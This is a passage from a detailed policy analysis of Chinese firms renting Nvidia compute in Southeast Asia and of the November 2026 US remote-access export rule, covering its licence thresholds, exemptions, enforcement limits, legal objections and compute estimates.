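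No official figure exists for how many chips Chinese companies rent. King estimated between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents worldwide. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those sold to China, those sold to companies that do not rent out compute, and those set aside for American frontier laboratories. That left about 9 million available to rent commercially, and the upper bound assumes Chinese companies rented all of them. The lower bound comes from press reports about particular deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

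The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave a similar figure in October 2026. It reported that remote access would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a Russian summary, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2027 forecast was published before the November rule, so it shows how fast renting might have grown without it.

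These estimates agree more closely than their methods justify, because several depend on the same cluster. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, credited the partnership between ByteDance and Oracle with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. Citing SemiAnalysis, Grunewald wrote that the two companies' largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, would perhaps reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100-equivalents.

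The ByteDance and Oracle cluster would therefore hold over 90% of the regional compute derived from Zakaria's count, and nearly as much as King's lower bound for the whole world. King is very unlikely to have counted it at full size, since other reported deals would easily fill the remaining 45,000 H100-equivalents in that lower bound. Zakaria describes the cluster as his biggest variable. Its size was a forecast, and neither company has published the number of chips. If it were half as large, the region's share of Chinese compute would fall by several percentage points.

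### Megawatts, contracts and owners

Data-centre capacity is usually estimated in megawatts. Garcia Herrero and her colleagues estimate that 32% of live capacity in the hub states is China-linked, based on known owners and tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is over 45%. Their upper bound for the four countries together is 63%, which assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese. The gap implies that they could not identify the tenants of about 31% of the capacity.

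IFP also projects 32% for 2027, but the match is a coincidence. IFP's figure is a share of the total computing power of all chips that Chinese companies can use, while the Natixis figure is a share of the hub states' data centres, including halls used for bank servers and stored photographs. Even if Chinese companies occupied every data centre in Malaysia, they might still do most of their computing at home.

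A data centre can also count as "China-linked" through either its owner or its tenant. A Chinese-owned building may have an American tenant, and counting it makes 32% too high as a measure of Chinese use. But an American tenant such as Oracle may rent the chips in a building to ByteDance, and a count based only on owners and direct tenants would miss that use. These errors work in opposite directions and their relative size is unknown, so 32% is not a safe minimum for Chinese use.

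Forecasts for Johor vary more widely, because some count buildings that do not exist yet. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 Chinese business magazine article, cites Structure Research as saying that contracted capacity in the state grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300. Contracted capacity includes space that is reserved but unfinished. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* gives a development pipeline of 8,542 megawatts, but describes it as potential future supply. Johor's largest known AI campus had 473 megawatts in October 2026.

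China's data-centre capacity is also hard to measure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. They counted over 24 gigawatts across more than a thousand facilities, but that total covers all data centres, and much of the capacity has nothing to do with AI.

Nvidia's accounts and customs records do not show how much Chinese AI training runs in the region, though they seem more reliable than other sources. Caijing notes that customers billed in Singapore provide about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but over 99% of the chips billed there go elsewhere. The billing address is where the customer receives its invoice, and the chips may never enter the country.

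Two countries' customs records of the same server trade may not match. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports from its server imports would therefore overstate the equipment still in Malaysia by about $3 billion.

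### From megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts the IT power of DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor, meaning the power its computers can draw, at 473 megawatts. Epoch AI calculates that cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50%, so the whole facility could need 570 to 710 megawatts. Anyone estimating training capacity from the size of the grid connection has to subtract this overhead first.

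Epoch believes that the campus uses Nvidia H100s and B300s. The two oldest buildings have 50 megawatts and about 34,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and the network. The other eight have 423 megawatts. Epoch's figures imply about 1.9 kilowatts for each B300 on the same basis, if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s:

423,000 kW ÷ 1.9 kW ≈ 220,000 B300s

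220,000 × 2.5 = 550,000 H100-equivalents

550,000 + 34,000 = 584,000 H100-equivalents

The time for a training run is then:

time = C ÷ (N × p × u)

Here C is the size of the run, N the number of H100-equivalents, p the peak speed of one H100 and u the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice. For a run of 10^26 operations, at 16-bit precision and 40% of the peak:

time = 10^26 ÷ (584,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 430,000 seconds, or 5 days

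A run ten times as large would take about 50 days.

Five days is the best case, because it assumes that one tenant controls every chip and that fast links join all ten buildings. Epoch groups buildings into a campus when they are close together and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not they are networked, and Epoch does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. Keeping hundreds of thousands of chips at 40% of their peak on a single job would also be difficult. One of the newer buildings, with about 69,000 H100-equivalents, could complete the same run in six weeks without being linked to the others.

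About half of the estimated compute also depends on an assumption about construction. Epoch saw four of the buildings nearly complete in April 2026. It allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them into full use, so it counted them as operating from 2 October. Without them, the campus has 282,000 H100-equivalents and would need a little over ten days.

The type of chip matters just as much. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use and that, by Epoch's estimate, has Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The campus provides 123,000 H100-equivalents and needs 1.8 kilowatts for each, compared with 0.8 at Nusajaya. A megawatt in Johor therefore supplies more than twice as much compute as one at the Inner Mongolia campus, so comparing Malaysia and China by megawatts would understate what Chinese companies gain by renting.

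The same formula shows what the reported clusters in the region could do. The Decoder reported that ByteDance has been working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, on plans for about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Tencent is to use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia through the British company Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta and the disputed one that trained Kimi K3 bring the total to five. The table counts each Blackwell chip, whether B200, B300 or GB300, as 2.5 H100s.

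| Cluster | Reported chips | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Oracle, Southeast Asia (forecast) | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | 5 days |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | 1 month |
| Moonshot, perhaps in Thailand | 20,000 Nvidia chips, either H200s or Blackwells | 20,000 to 50,000 | 2 to 5 months |
| Tencent and Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | 6 months |
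| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwells | 5,800 | 17 months |

The ByteDance and Oracle cluster makes up about four-fifths of the total. At 1.9 kilowatts a chip, it would need around 475 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity of the Nusajaya campus. Garcia Herrero writes that DayOne is tied to China mainly through ByteDance, so the estimates for the cluster and the campus may include many of the same chips. Nobody has confirmed this, but adding them together could count several hundred thousand H100-equivalents twice. If the cluster is at Nusajaya, it grew later than Grunewald expected, because the campus had less than half of its present compute in April.

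The smaller clusters may matter more to the dispute about the rule. A company could train a large model in two months on 50,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the compute at Nusajaya. A control that removed 90% of Chinese renting in the region could still leave enough compute for a frontier training run, if one developer could use what remained.

### Training and other uses

Chinese companies have good reason to use the region for training in particular, because fast chips are scarce in China and inference can run on slower ones. Several people in the data-centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training abroad and running the models at home.

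Evidence from inside China fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese laboratories use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from most of its data. Job advertisements can show which chips engineers work with, but not where those chips are. A laboratory that avoids Huawei chips for pre-training may be using Nvidia chips in Johor, or older or smuggled ones in China.

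Tan tentatively claims that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly in the region. This is still the most direct claim, but it is based on press reports and covers only two companies.

By contrast, Zakaria thought Chinese companies probably could not use rented chips abroad for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. He is probably wrong, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. A commenter on his article made the same objection and suggested that China's restrictions on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle.

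Some of the rented compute clearly serves purposes other than training. The Decoder reports that ByteDance planned to use the Aolani chips for research outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad, so it has reason to serve those users from outside China. Some of its computing there may go to recommendation, which continuously ranks videos and products for each user and is neither frontier language model training nor chatbot inference. Moonshot mainly wanted inference capacity when it looked for Nvidia chips in Europe, though it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

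An estimate of how much training China does might narrow the range. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated the compute that China's AI companies need, without counting their chips. He started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised this by half because he thinks Chinese labs understate what they use. He then scaled the result up to cover five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military-related bodies, with allowances for failed experiments and for image and video models. This gave a total of 298 million H100-equivalent hours of training a year. Assuming training clusters run for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, he calculated that China needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training.

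If Corvino is right, the region's roughly 680,000 rented H100-equivalents could do all of China's training five times over. The Nusajaya campus alone, at 80% use, could do a year's worth of that training in under four weeks. Most of the rented chips would then have to be idle or used for something other than training.

But his estimate is probably too low for 2026. A single training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. His total for all of China would therefore allow only about four such runs a year, with nothing left for experiments. DeepSeek V3 was a much smaller model from 2024, and its training was unusually efficient. Developers have since trained larger models and used more compute to improve them after pre-training.

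Both ChinaTalk articles put China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this agreement is weak evidence for the method. The workloads in Corvino's estimate need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and he reached 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of all Chinese chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million. His figure for training does not depend on this assumption.

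The region's share of China's compute is therefore a poor guide to its share of training. Even at only 15% of China's total, the rented compute in the hub states is enough to host most of China's large training runs. But they could host very few if ByteDance uses most of its chips there for TikTok and its customers abroad. Press reports make it more likely that most of the large training runs for Alibaba's and ByteDance's leading models take place in the region. There is not enough evidence to give a percentage for Chinese AI as a whole.

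### The missing records

Cloud operators could answer most of these questions from their own records, which show what each customer pays for, which chips it gets and how heavily it uses them. Large training jobs also tend to be recognisable, because thousands of linked chips start together, exchange data heavily and run near their limit for weeks. Chips serving users' requests tend to be busier by day than by night. Training is harder to distinguish when developers generate practice answers and train on them in the same cluster, so even an operator with full records might have to ask the customer what a job was for.

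Few of these records are public. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute individual developers use, whoever owns the chips, but it initially covers only American developers. The US government also seems to have lacked complete information. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* reported in August 2026 that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented chips overseas.

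Nvidia and its partners may now have to keep some of the figures needed to measure how much Chinese AI training runs in the region. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota. A partner would have to record which of its business is Chinese to show that it meets the quota, though a Chinese company that rents through an intermediary could still go uncounted.

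Oracle could make the most useful single disclosure by reporting how many chips it has in Johor, how many of them ByteDance uses, and how many ByteDance can link for one job. Those figures would confirm or correct the largest item in every count of Chinese renting in the region. Alibaba's contracts would be the next most useful, because its reported payments to Megaspeed and other operators suggest a large amount of compute that nobody has converted into a number of chips. Measuring what the November rule takes away would require records from before 19 November 2026, because tenants may since have left, moved their training elsewhere or changed the company that signs the lease.

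## What the November 2026 rule requires and where it can fail

The November 2026 rule controls rented compute through the chips that supply it. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies a large amount of compute. An operator also needs a licence if it later starts using its chips for this purpose. A separate requirement, the destination licence, covers shipments to the hub states and Brazil regardless of who the tenants are. The two requirements overlap, so a single order for a data centre in Johor may need both licences.

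### The remote-access control

BIS put this control in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. It applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. US law also covers chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's, which come mostly from factories in Taiwan. A Malaysian operator that bought its servers from a Taiwanese dealer therefore needs the licence, as an American exporter does. Many US export rules exempt a foreign-made product if its American content is small enough. Morrison Foerster points out that § 744.24 has no such minimum, so building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the licence requirement.

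The control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those in Japan and Germany as well as the hub states. It seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay there are never exported. It identifies customers by the headquarters test that has applied to sales since November 2023. More than twenty countries are under US arms embargoes, but China is the only one with an AI industry large enough to matter here.

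A seller needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the sale. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of that use, and can infer this awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. A server dealer has knowledge if the operator mentions that a Shanghai start-up has reserved the racks. A dealer probably also has knowledge if it sees that a customer with four employees is paying with money from Hangzhou and asks no questions. But a dealer who asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies lacks knowledge, and so doesn't need the licence.

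A licence is required when the compute supplied exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. The total covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a cluster between two networked buildings.

It is less clear whose compute counts toward the total. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries and in another to "an entity" headquartered there. Ten small Chinese start-ups in one building could together push the operator over the limit if all Chinese tenants' compute is combined, but not if each tenant has its own allowance. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of calculating the total to be key subjects of public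 comment. In the meantime, a cautious operator will use the combined total.

The duty continues after the sale. If an operator bought chips for Malaysian banks and later lets a Chinese developer use enough of them to cross the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the change needs a licence. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original purchase. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, foresaw this shift in February 2026, before BIS wrote the rule. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), its paper, describes restricting remote access as a move from blocking single shipments to managing how compute is accumulated and used over time. Use has to be managed over time because a tenant can change what it runs at any point.

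BIS reviews applications to rent chips under § 744.24 case by case, but applies a presumption of denial when a Chinese company's subsidiary seeks to buy Blackwell chips. The policy on renting is therefore milder on paper, but the rule could work as either a near-ban or a permit system, depending on decisions BIS has yet to make.

Two provisions soften the control. It does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The rule also gives operators 90 days to obtain a licence, but only if they were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

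### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can supply 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the limit.

TPP varies among Blackwell chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the speed-up from skipping zeros, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. At 16 bits the GB300's TPP would be only about 40,000, but BIS decided in 2023 to use a chip's highest TPP across bit lengths.

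| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence | The same in H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | about 757 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | about 500 |

A Chinese developer training at 16 bits therefore gets about a third less computing power from its allowance if it rents the newest chips. These chips often come in whole racks. Two 72-chip GB300 racks stay under the threshold, but a third would exceed it.

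All of these quantities are tiny compared with a leading training cluster. The cluster that ByteDance and Oracle were forecast to share in Southeast Asia would have 625,000 H100-equivalents, more than 800 times the threshold. The cluster that trained Kimi K3 was between 26 and 66 times the threshold, depending on which chips it had. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta was seven or eight times the threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s would take about ten and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

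They would not be useless, though. DeepSeek V3's 2.788 million chip-hours were on a version of the H100 that calculates just as fast:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,680 hours, or 5 months

The unlicensed allowance at one data centre is enough to repeat the training of one of the best open models of 2024, given enough time and engineers as skilled as DeepSeek's. The threshold seems well placed to stop the largest training runs, and it leaves room for university groups, experiments and fine-tuning existing models.

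The more serious problem is that a developer can have several allowances. If the 20,000 chips reported for Moonshot were H200s, a developer would need 27 unlinked data centres, with no more than 757 chips each, to get that many. Pre-training a large model across 27 sites would be slow and awkward because the chips have to pool their corrections constantly. If the developer connected the sites with its own fast network, they might also count as "linked" under the rule, but an operator that saw only its own building might never find out.

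Inference is much easier than training to split across sites. A developer could answer users' requests from 27 places, or generate practice answers there and send them to a single centre in China to train on. BIS intends the rule to cover compute for "training or running" advanced models, but developers can get around it much more easily by spreading out the work of running models than by spreading out training.

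### The destination licence

The second licence depends on location. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed permission to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, even if the operator has no Chinese tenants. BIS mentions no minimum quantity for this requirement, and the 12 million threshold does not apply to it.

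Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt. The exemption comes with a reporting duty, which falls on the exporter or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Qualifying shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive.

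The rule's remaining substantive change gives chip factories and packagers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a designer in one of the affected countries is not an AI chip.

### Three operators

Suppose an American cloud company with a data centre in Johor orders 10,000 B300s. It needs no destination licence, even if it rents the building from a Malaysian landlord, because the chips are going to an American company. The exporter reports the shipment. But if the cloud company wants to let a Chinese developer train language models on 5,000 of the chips, it needs a licence under § 744.24, like anyone else.

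Oracle's reported business with ByteDance is a case of this kind. If ByteDance uses some of the chips to rank TikTok videos and others to train its Doubao models, only the chips used for training need a licence. Oracle would have to keep checking which chips ByteDance uses for each task.

A Malaysian operator whose tenants are local banks and hospitals has the opposite problem. It can keep running the chips it already owns, but it needs a destination licence for its next 500, even though no Chinese company is involved. It must wait for BIS to grant the licence, while its American competitor nearby does not need to wait. Selling used servers to another Malaysian operator may also require a licence. If one of its tenants turned out to be a subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, this would not trigger the remote-access control as long as the subsidiary, and any other Chinese customers, stayed below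 the threshold.

The third operator, in Singapore, has rented 2,000 H200s to a Chinese developer since 2025. Their combined TPP is 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. By 17 February the operator must obtain a licence or reduce the tenant to 757 chips and find another customer for the other 1,243. Splitting the tenant's chips among three unlinked sites would also comply, but two sites would not be enough because 1,000 H200s still exceed the limit for one site. Moving the chips might also require a destination licence, which covers transfers within Singapore and shipments to Johor. If the tenant wants to expand, the operator will need both licences for the additional chips.

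INF Tech's rental in Jakarta needed no licence on the usual reading of the rules in 2025, but it would now need two. The seller would need one from BIS before shipping the racks to an Indonesian company, and INF Tech's use of them would need another because it would be far above the threshold.

### Finding the parent company

BIS expects data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But the licence itself depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Due diligence would reveal a Chinese minority shareholder in a Singapore company, yet the company could still pass the headquarters test.

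A developer that wants to hide can rent through a reseller in a third country, or have a friendly company with no corporate tie to it sign the lease. It can also genuinely move its headquarters to Singapore, which may put it outside the rule.

The rule covers indirect supply, so on paper, renting through a reseller doesn't avoid it. An operator that rents 10,000 chips to an unknown reseller in Bangkok could hardly claim it had no reason to ask who would use them. The Alibaba and Moonshot arrangement would also be easier to catch than it first appears. If Alibaba rented the chips and passed them to Moonshot, the operator would need a licence to supply Alibaba, even if it had never heard of Moonshot.

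The rule is hard to enforce against a reseller that looks ordinary, has some real customers and lies about one of them. The operator doesn't know about the lie, so it has broken no rule, and the reseller may be a company with an office and no assets. BIS can put the reseller on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, but by then the training run has finished and the weights are in China. The knowledge test punishes carelessness fairly well, but it works against competent deception only if someone checks how the chips are actually used. A tenant just above the threshold is hard to notice from outside. 758 H100s, at the roughly 1.5 kilowatts each needs at Nusajaya, draw little more than one megawatt, in a region where a single campus can have 473 megawatts.

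### When a cluster recommends videos

The recommender exemption has a sensible purpose. Without it, TikTok might need a US licence to choose videos for users in Jakarta, and so might every Chinese online shop with customers in the region. But the exemption depends on what a program is for, and the same Nvidia chips can run both exempt and non-exempt programs, so a tenant can switch from one to the other without moving any hardware.

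An operator has some clues to whether a tenant is training a recommender or pre-training a language model. A company usually retrains its recommender on fresh clicks and purchases, with large tables of users and products held in memory, while pre-training puts a long, steady load on the hardware. These differences are fading because companies now build recommenders with the same kind of neural network as language models and train them on large clusters too. The load on the power supply or the network may therefore no longer be enough to tell the two apart. The operator could find out by inspecting the tenant's programs, but cloud customers pay partly for a supplier that will not do that.

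A small amount of mislabelling inside a large exempt cluster could matter more than dozens of small tenants that break the threshold. Suppose half of the forecast ByteDance and Oracle cluster, about 312,000 H100-equivalents, does recommendation and keeps running without a licence. If ByteDance moved a sixth of those chips to language models and still called the work recommendation, it would have more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Both shares are assumptions, and nobody has published evidence that ByteDance does this or plans to. It would also be taking a considerable legal risk, because Washington can subpoena its American supplier.

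To make the exemption easier to police, BIS could ask operators to keep recommendation on separate machines without the fast connections needed for large training runs, log which jobs use more than a certain number of chips, and have the tenant certify the purpose in writing. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider separating compute for Chinese customers from that for others, though its concern is the threshold rather than the exemption. With separate machines, ByteDance would lose some flexibility, and some efficiency if its recommenders also need fast connections.

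### Who will process the applications

BIS has to decide on the licences, examine the monthly reports, and check whether operators in at least five countries are telling the truth about their tenants. It was already short of staff for this kind of work before the rule. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote in a report for the Center for a New American Security that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That August, Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at the bureau, and a US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. In the 2023 fiscal year, an application had taken 38 days on average. BIS may have hired people and cleared applications since then, but the new rule adds work that is more demanding.

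The shortage has shaped the design of such rules before. When the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said that the rule's designers knew they lacked money and had problems with licensing, so they planned to scrutinise big shipments and big data centres and exempt many smaller ones. The remote-access control takes a similar approach with its threshold. The destination licence instead puts a Thai university ordering a few servers in the same queue as an operator ordering 20,000 chips, although the exemption for American recipients removes many of the largest orders from that queue.

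The rule requires existing suppliers to obtain a licence within 90 days, so an operator that applies promptly can still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. At the 2023 average processing time, it would get an answer with weeks to spare. With a backlog like that of 2025, it might have to cut off a paying tenant before BIS had reviewed its application. The delay would then have the same effect as a refusal, at least for a while. Some supporters of tight controls may not mind that outcome, but the delay would equally affect Malaysian operators with no Chinese tenants.

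BIS, the agency in charge of the controls, oddly announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and gave no reason for saying so. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The copy that BIS first put on display names the Department of Commerce as the issuing agency, while the version filed for publication names BIS. BIS may have meant to give credit, to show that the White House stands behind the rule, or to keep some distance from it, but the public documents do not show which. The statement is stranger still because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published days before the release, suggested that the rule could help Commerce push back against its critics.

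The political trigger was a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the announcement after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and was back in the job by early December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than its content. The Information had already reported in late August, in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, that a small group of officials was preparing such a rule, and Tom's Hardware, in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, expected industry to see it as soon as September.

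### Why these five countries

BIS justifies the list by the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the explanation that follows. A country's risk could well be higher than normal but still acceptable.

The case for this kind of licence starts with how many chips have been diverted. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, that would be roughly a million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips were Blackwells. The figure is above Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 but within its range. If it is roughly right, checking buyers before the chips leave is worth some inconvenience.

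The public cases support the choice of some countries better than others. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in criminal cases about diverted Nvidia servers. Indonesia's best-known case, INF Tech, was a rental in which the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. Brazil is even harder to explain from the public cases, which mostly concern Asia. Japan is not on the list, despite Tencent's large rental through a Japanese provider. BIS could fairly answer that the remote-access control covers rentals, including those in Japan. But that would weaken the case for listing Indonesia, if INF Tech is the reason it was included.

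The Secretary of Commerce can quickly add a country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A smuggler can still move faster, because it needs only a new company and a rented warehouse in another country. BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. These penalties would be severe for a country that depends on selling to the United States, but they may be too severe to impose over a few hundred servers, and host governments can recognise this.

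### Legal objections

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud falls outside the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Before the rule appeared, critics concluded that BIS lacked the power to regulate the renting of compute. Gear Live cites one attorney who said that Commerce has traditionally regulated goods in transit, not access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS explicit power to regulate such renting.

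The drafters seem to have planned for this objection. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but § 744.24 requires a licence to ship or transfer the chips and refers to remote access only to define the forbidden use. BIS has long controlled goods according to their intended use, such as ordinary machine tools meant for a missile factory. Wiley Rein reads the rule as keeping the old position on cloud computing but materially narrowing it.

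The argument is strongest for new shipments. It also works reasonably well when an operator gives an existing cluster to a new Chinese tenant, because the regulations count a change of use or user as a transfer. It is weakest when an operator bought its chips in 2024 and immediately rented them to a Chinese company, and the chips' location, user and use have not changed since. This may be why BIS warns that existing suppliers without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS can threaten to withhold new chips without proving that the existing service is a violation. The threat will persuade an operator that wants to grow, but one content to run its present servers until they wear out has less to lose.

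A lawsuit would face other obstacles. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for comments. The same act exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging regulations in court, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing suppliers need their licences. That gives it very little time to read the comments and revise the rule.

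Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and they are stronger in some cases than in others. BIS has an argument where the real buyer was a Chinese company behind a local name, because the headquarters test has applied to such sales since November 2023. For ordinary rentals from an independent operator, BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 weigh against the assertions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, goes further and argues that most of the Malaysian trade was a system that the US government chose for good reasons. That fairly describes renting, but it does not excuse false statements about who was buying.

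The dispute could discourage operators from applying for licences. An operator that applies to keep a Chinese tenant will presumably have to tell BIS who the tenant is, how many chips it uses and when it started using them. If BIS considers the earlier service illegal, the application could become evidence against the operator. A lawyer might reasonably advise the operator to end the lease before 17 February and file nothing, in which case BIS would not learn what the tenant had been training or where it went next.

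## What Chinese developers lose and what they can use instead

A Chinese developer that loses its lease in Johor can turn to Chinese chips, licensed H200s, rented compute elsewhere, smuggled chips, or methods that need less compute. Chinese factories will not be able to fill the gap for several years. Licensed H200s and data centres inside the United States could fill much of it sooner, but Washington controls access to both. How much training capability Chinese developers lose therefore depends more on Washington's next decisions than on Huawei.

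### The rush before the rule

Some Chinese companies tried to reserve compute before BIS announced the rule. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026), a Reuters report from 12 November, cites three people who said the companies feared that the Nvidia scandal would lead Washington to restrict remote access. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in Nvidia capacity overseas, and other companies had contacted data-centre operators. They expected the threat to come from Congress. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House by 369 to 22 and was pending in the Senate, but BIS announced its rule within days.

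Reserving capacity that late probably gained them little, because a reservation for chips not yet in use would not qualify for the rule's 90-day grace period. But the rush suggests that these companies had no equally good compute at home.

### Why companies train abroad and run models at home

Chinese developers reportedly train models abroad and run them in China, which makes sense partly because training and inference require different chip capabilities.

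A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Take a model with 40 billion 8-bit weights, which fill 40 gigabytes, running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and performs about 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so for one token:

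reading the weights: 40 ÷ 4,000 = 0.01 seconds, or 10 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 40 × 10^9 ÷ 10^15 = 0.00008 seconds, or 0.08 milliseconds

The chip is idle more than 99% of the time while data loads from memory. Nvidia's B300 reads from memory twice as fast, so it generates replies about twice as fast, even though it can do about 4.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

Operators leave less of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle when they answer many requests together, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. At about 125 requests, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation, so memory speed still matters. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed is the limit and Nvidia's full advantage applies. The same is true of prefill,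 the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's entire prompt at once.

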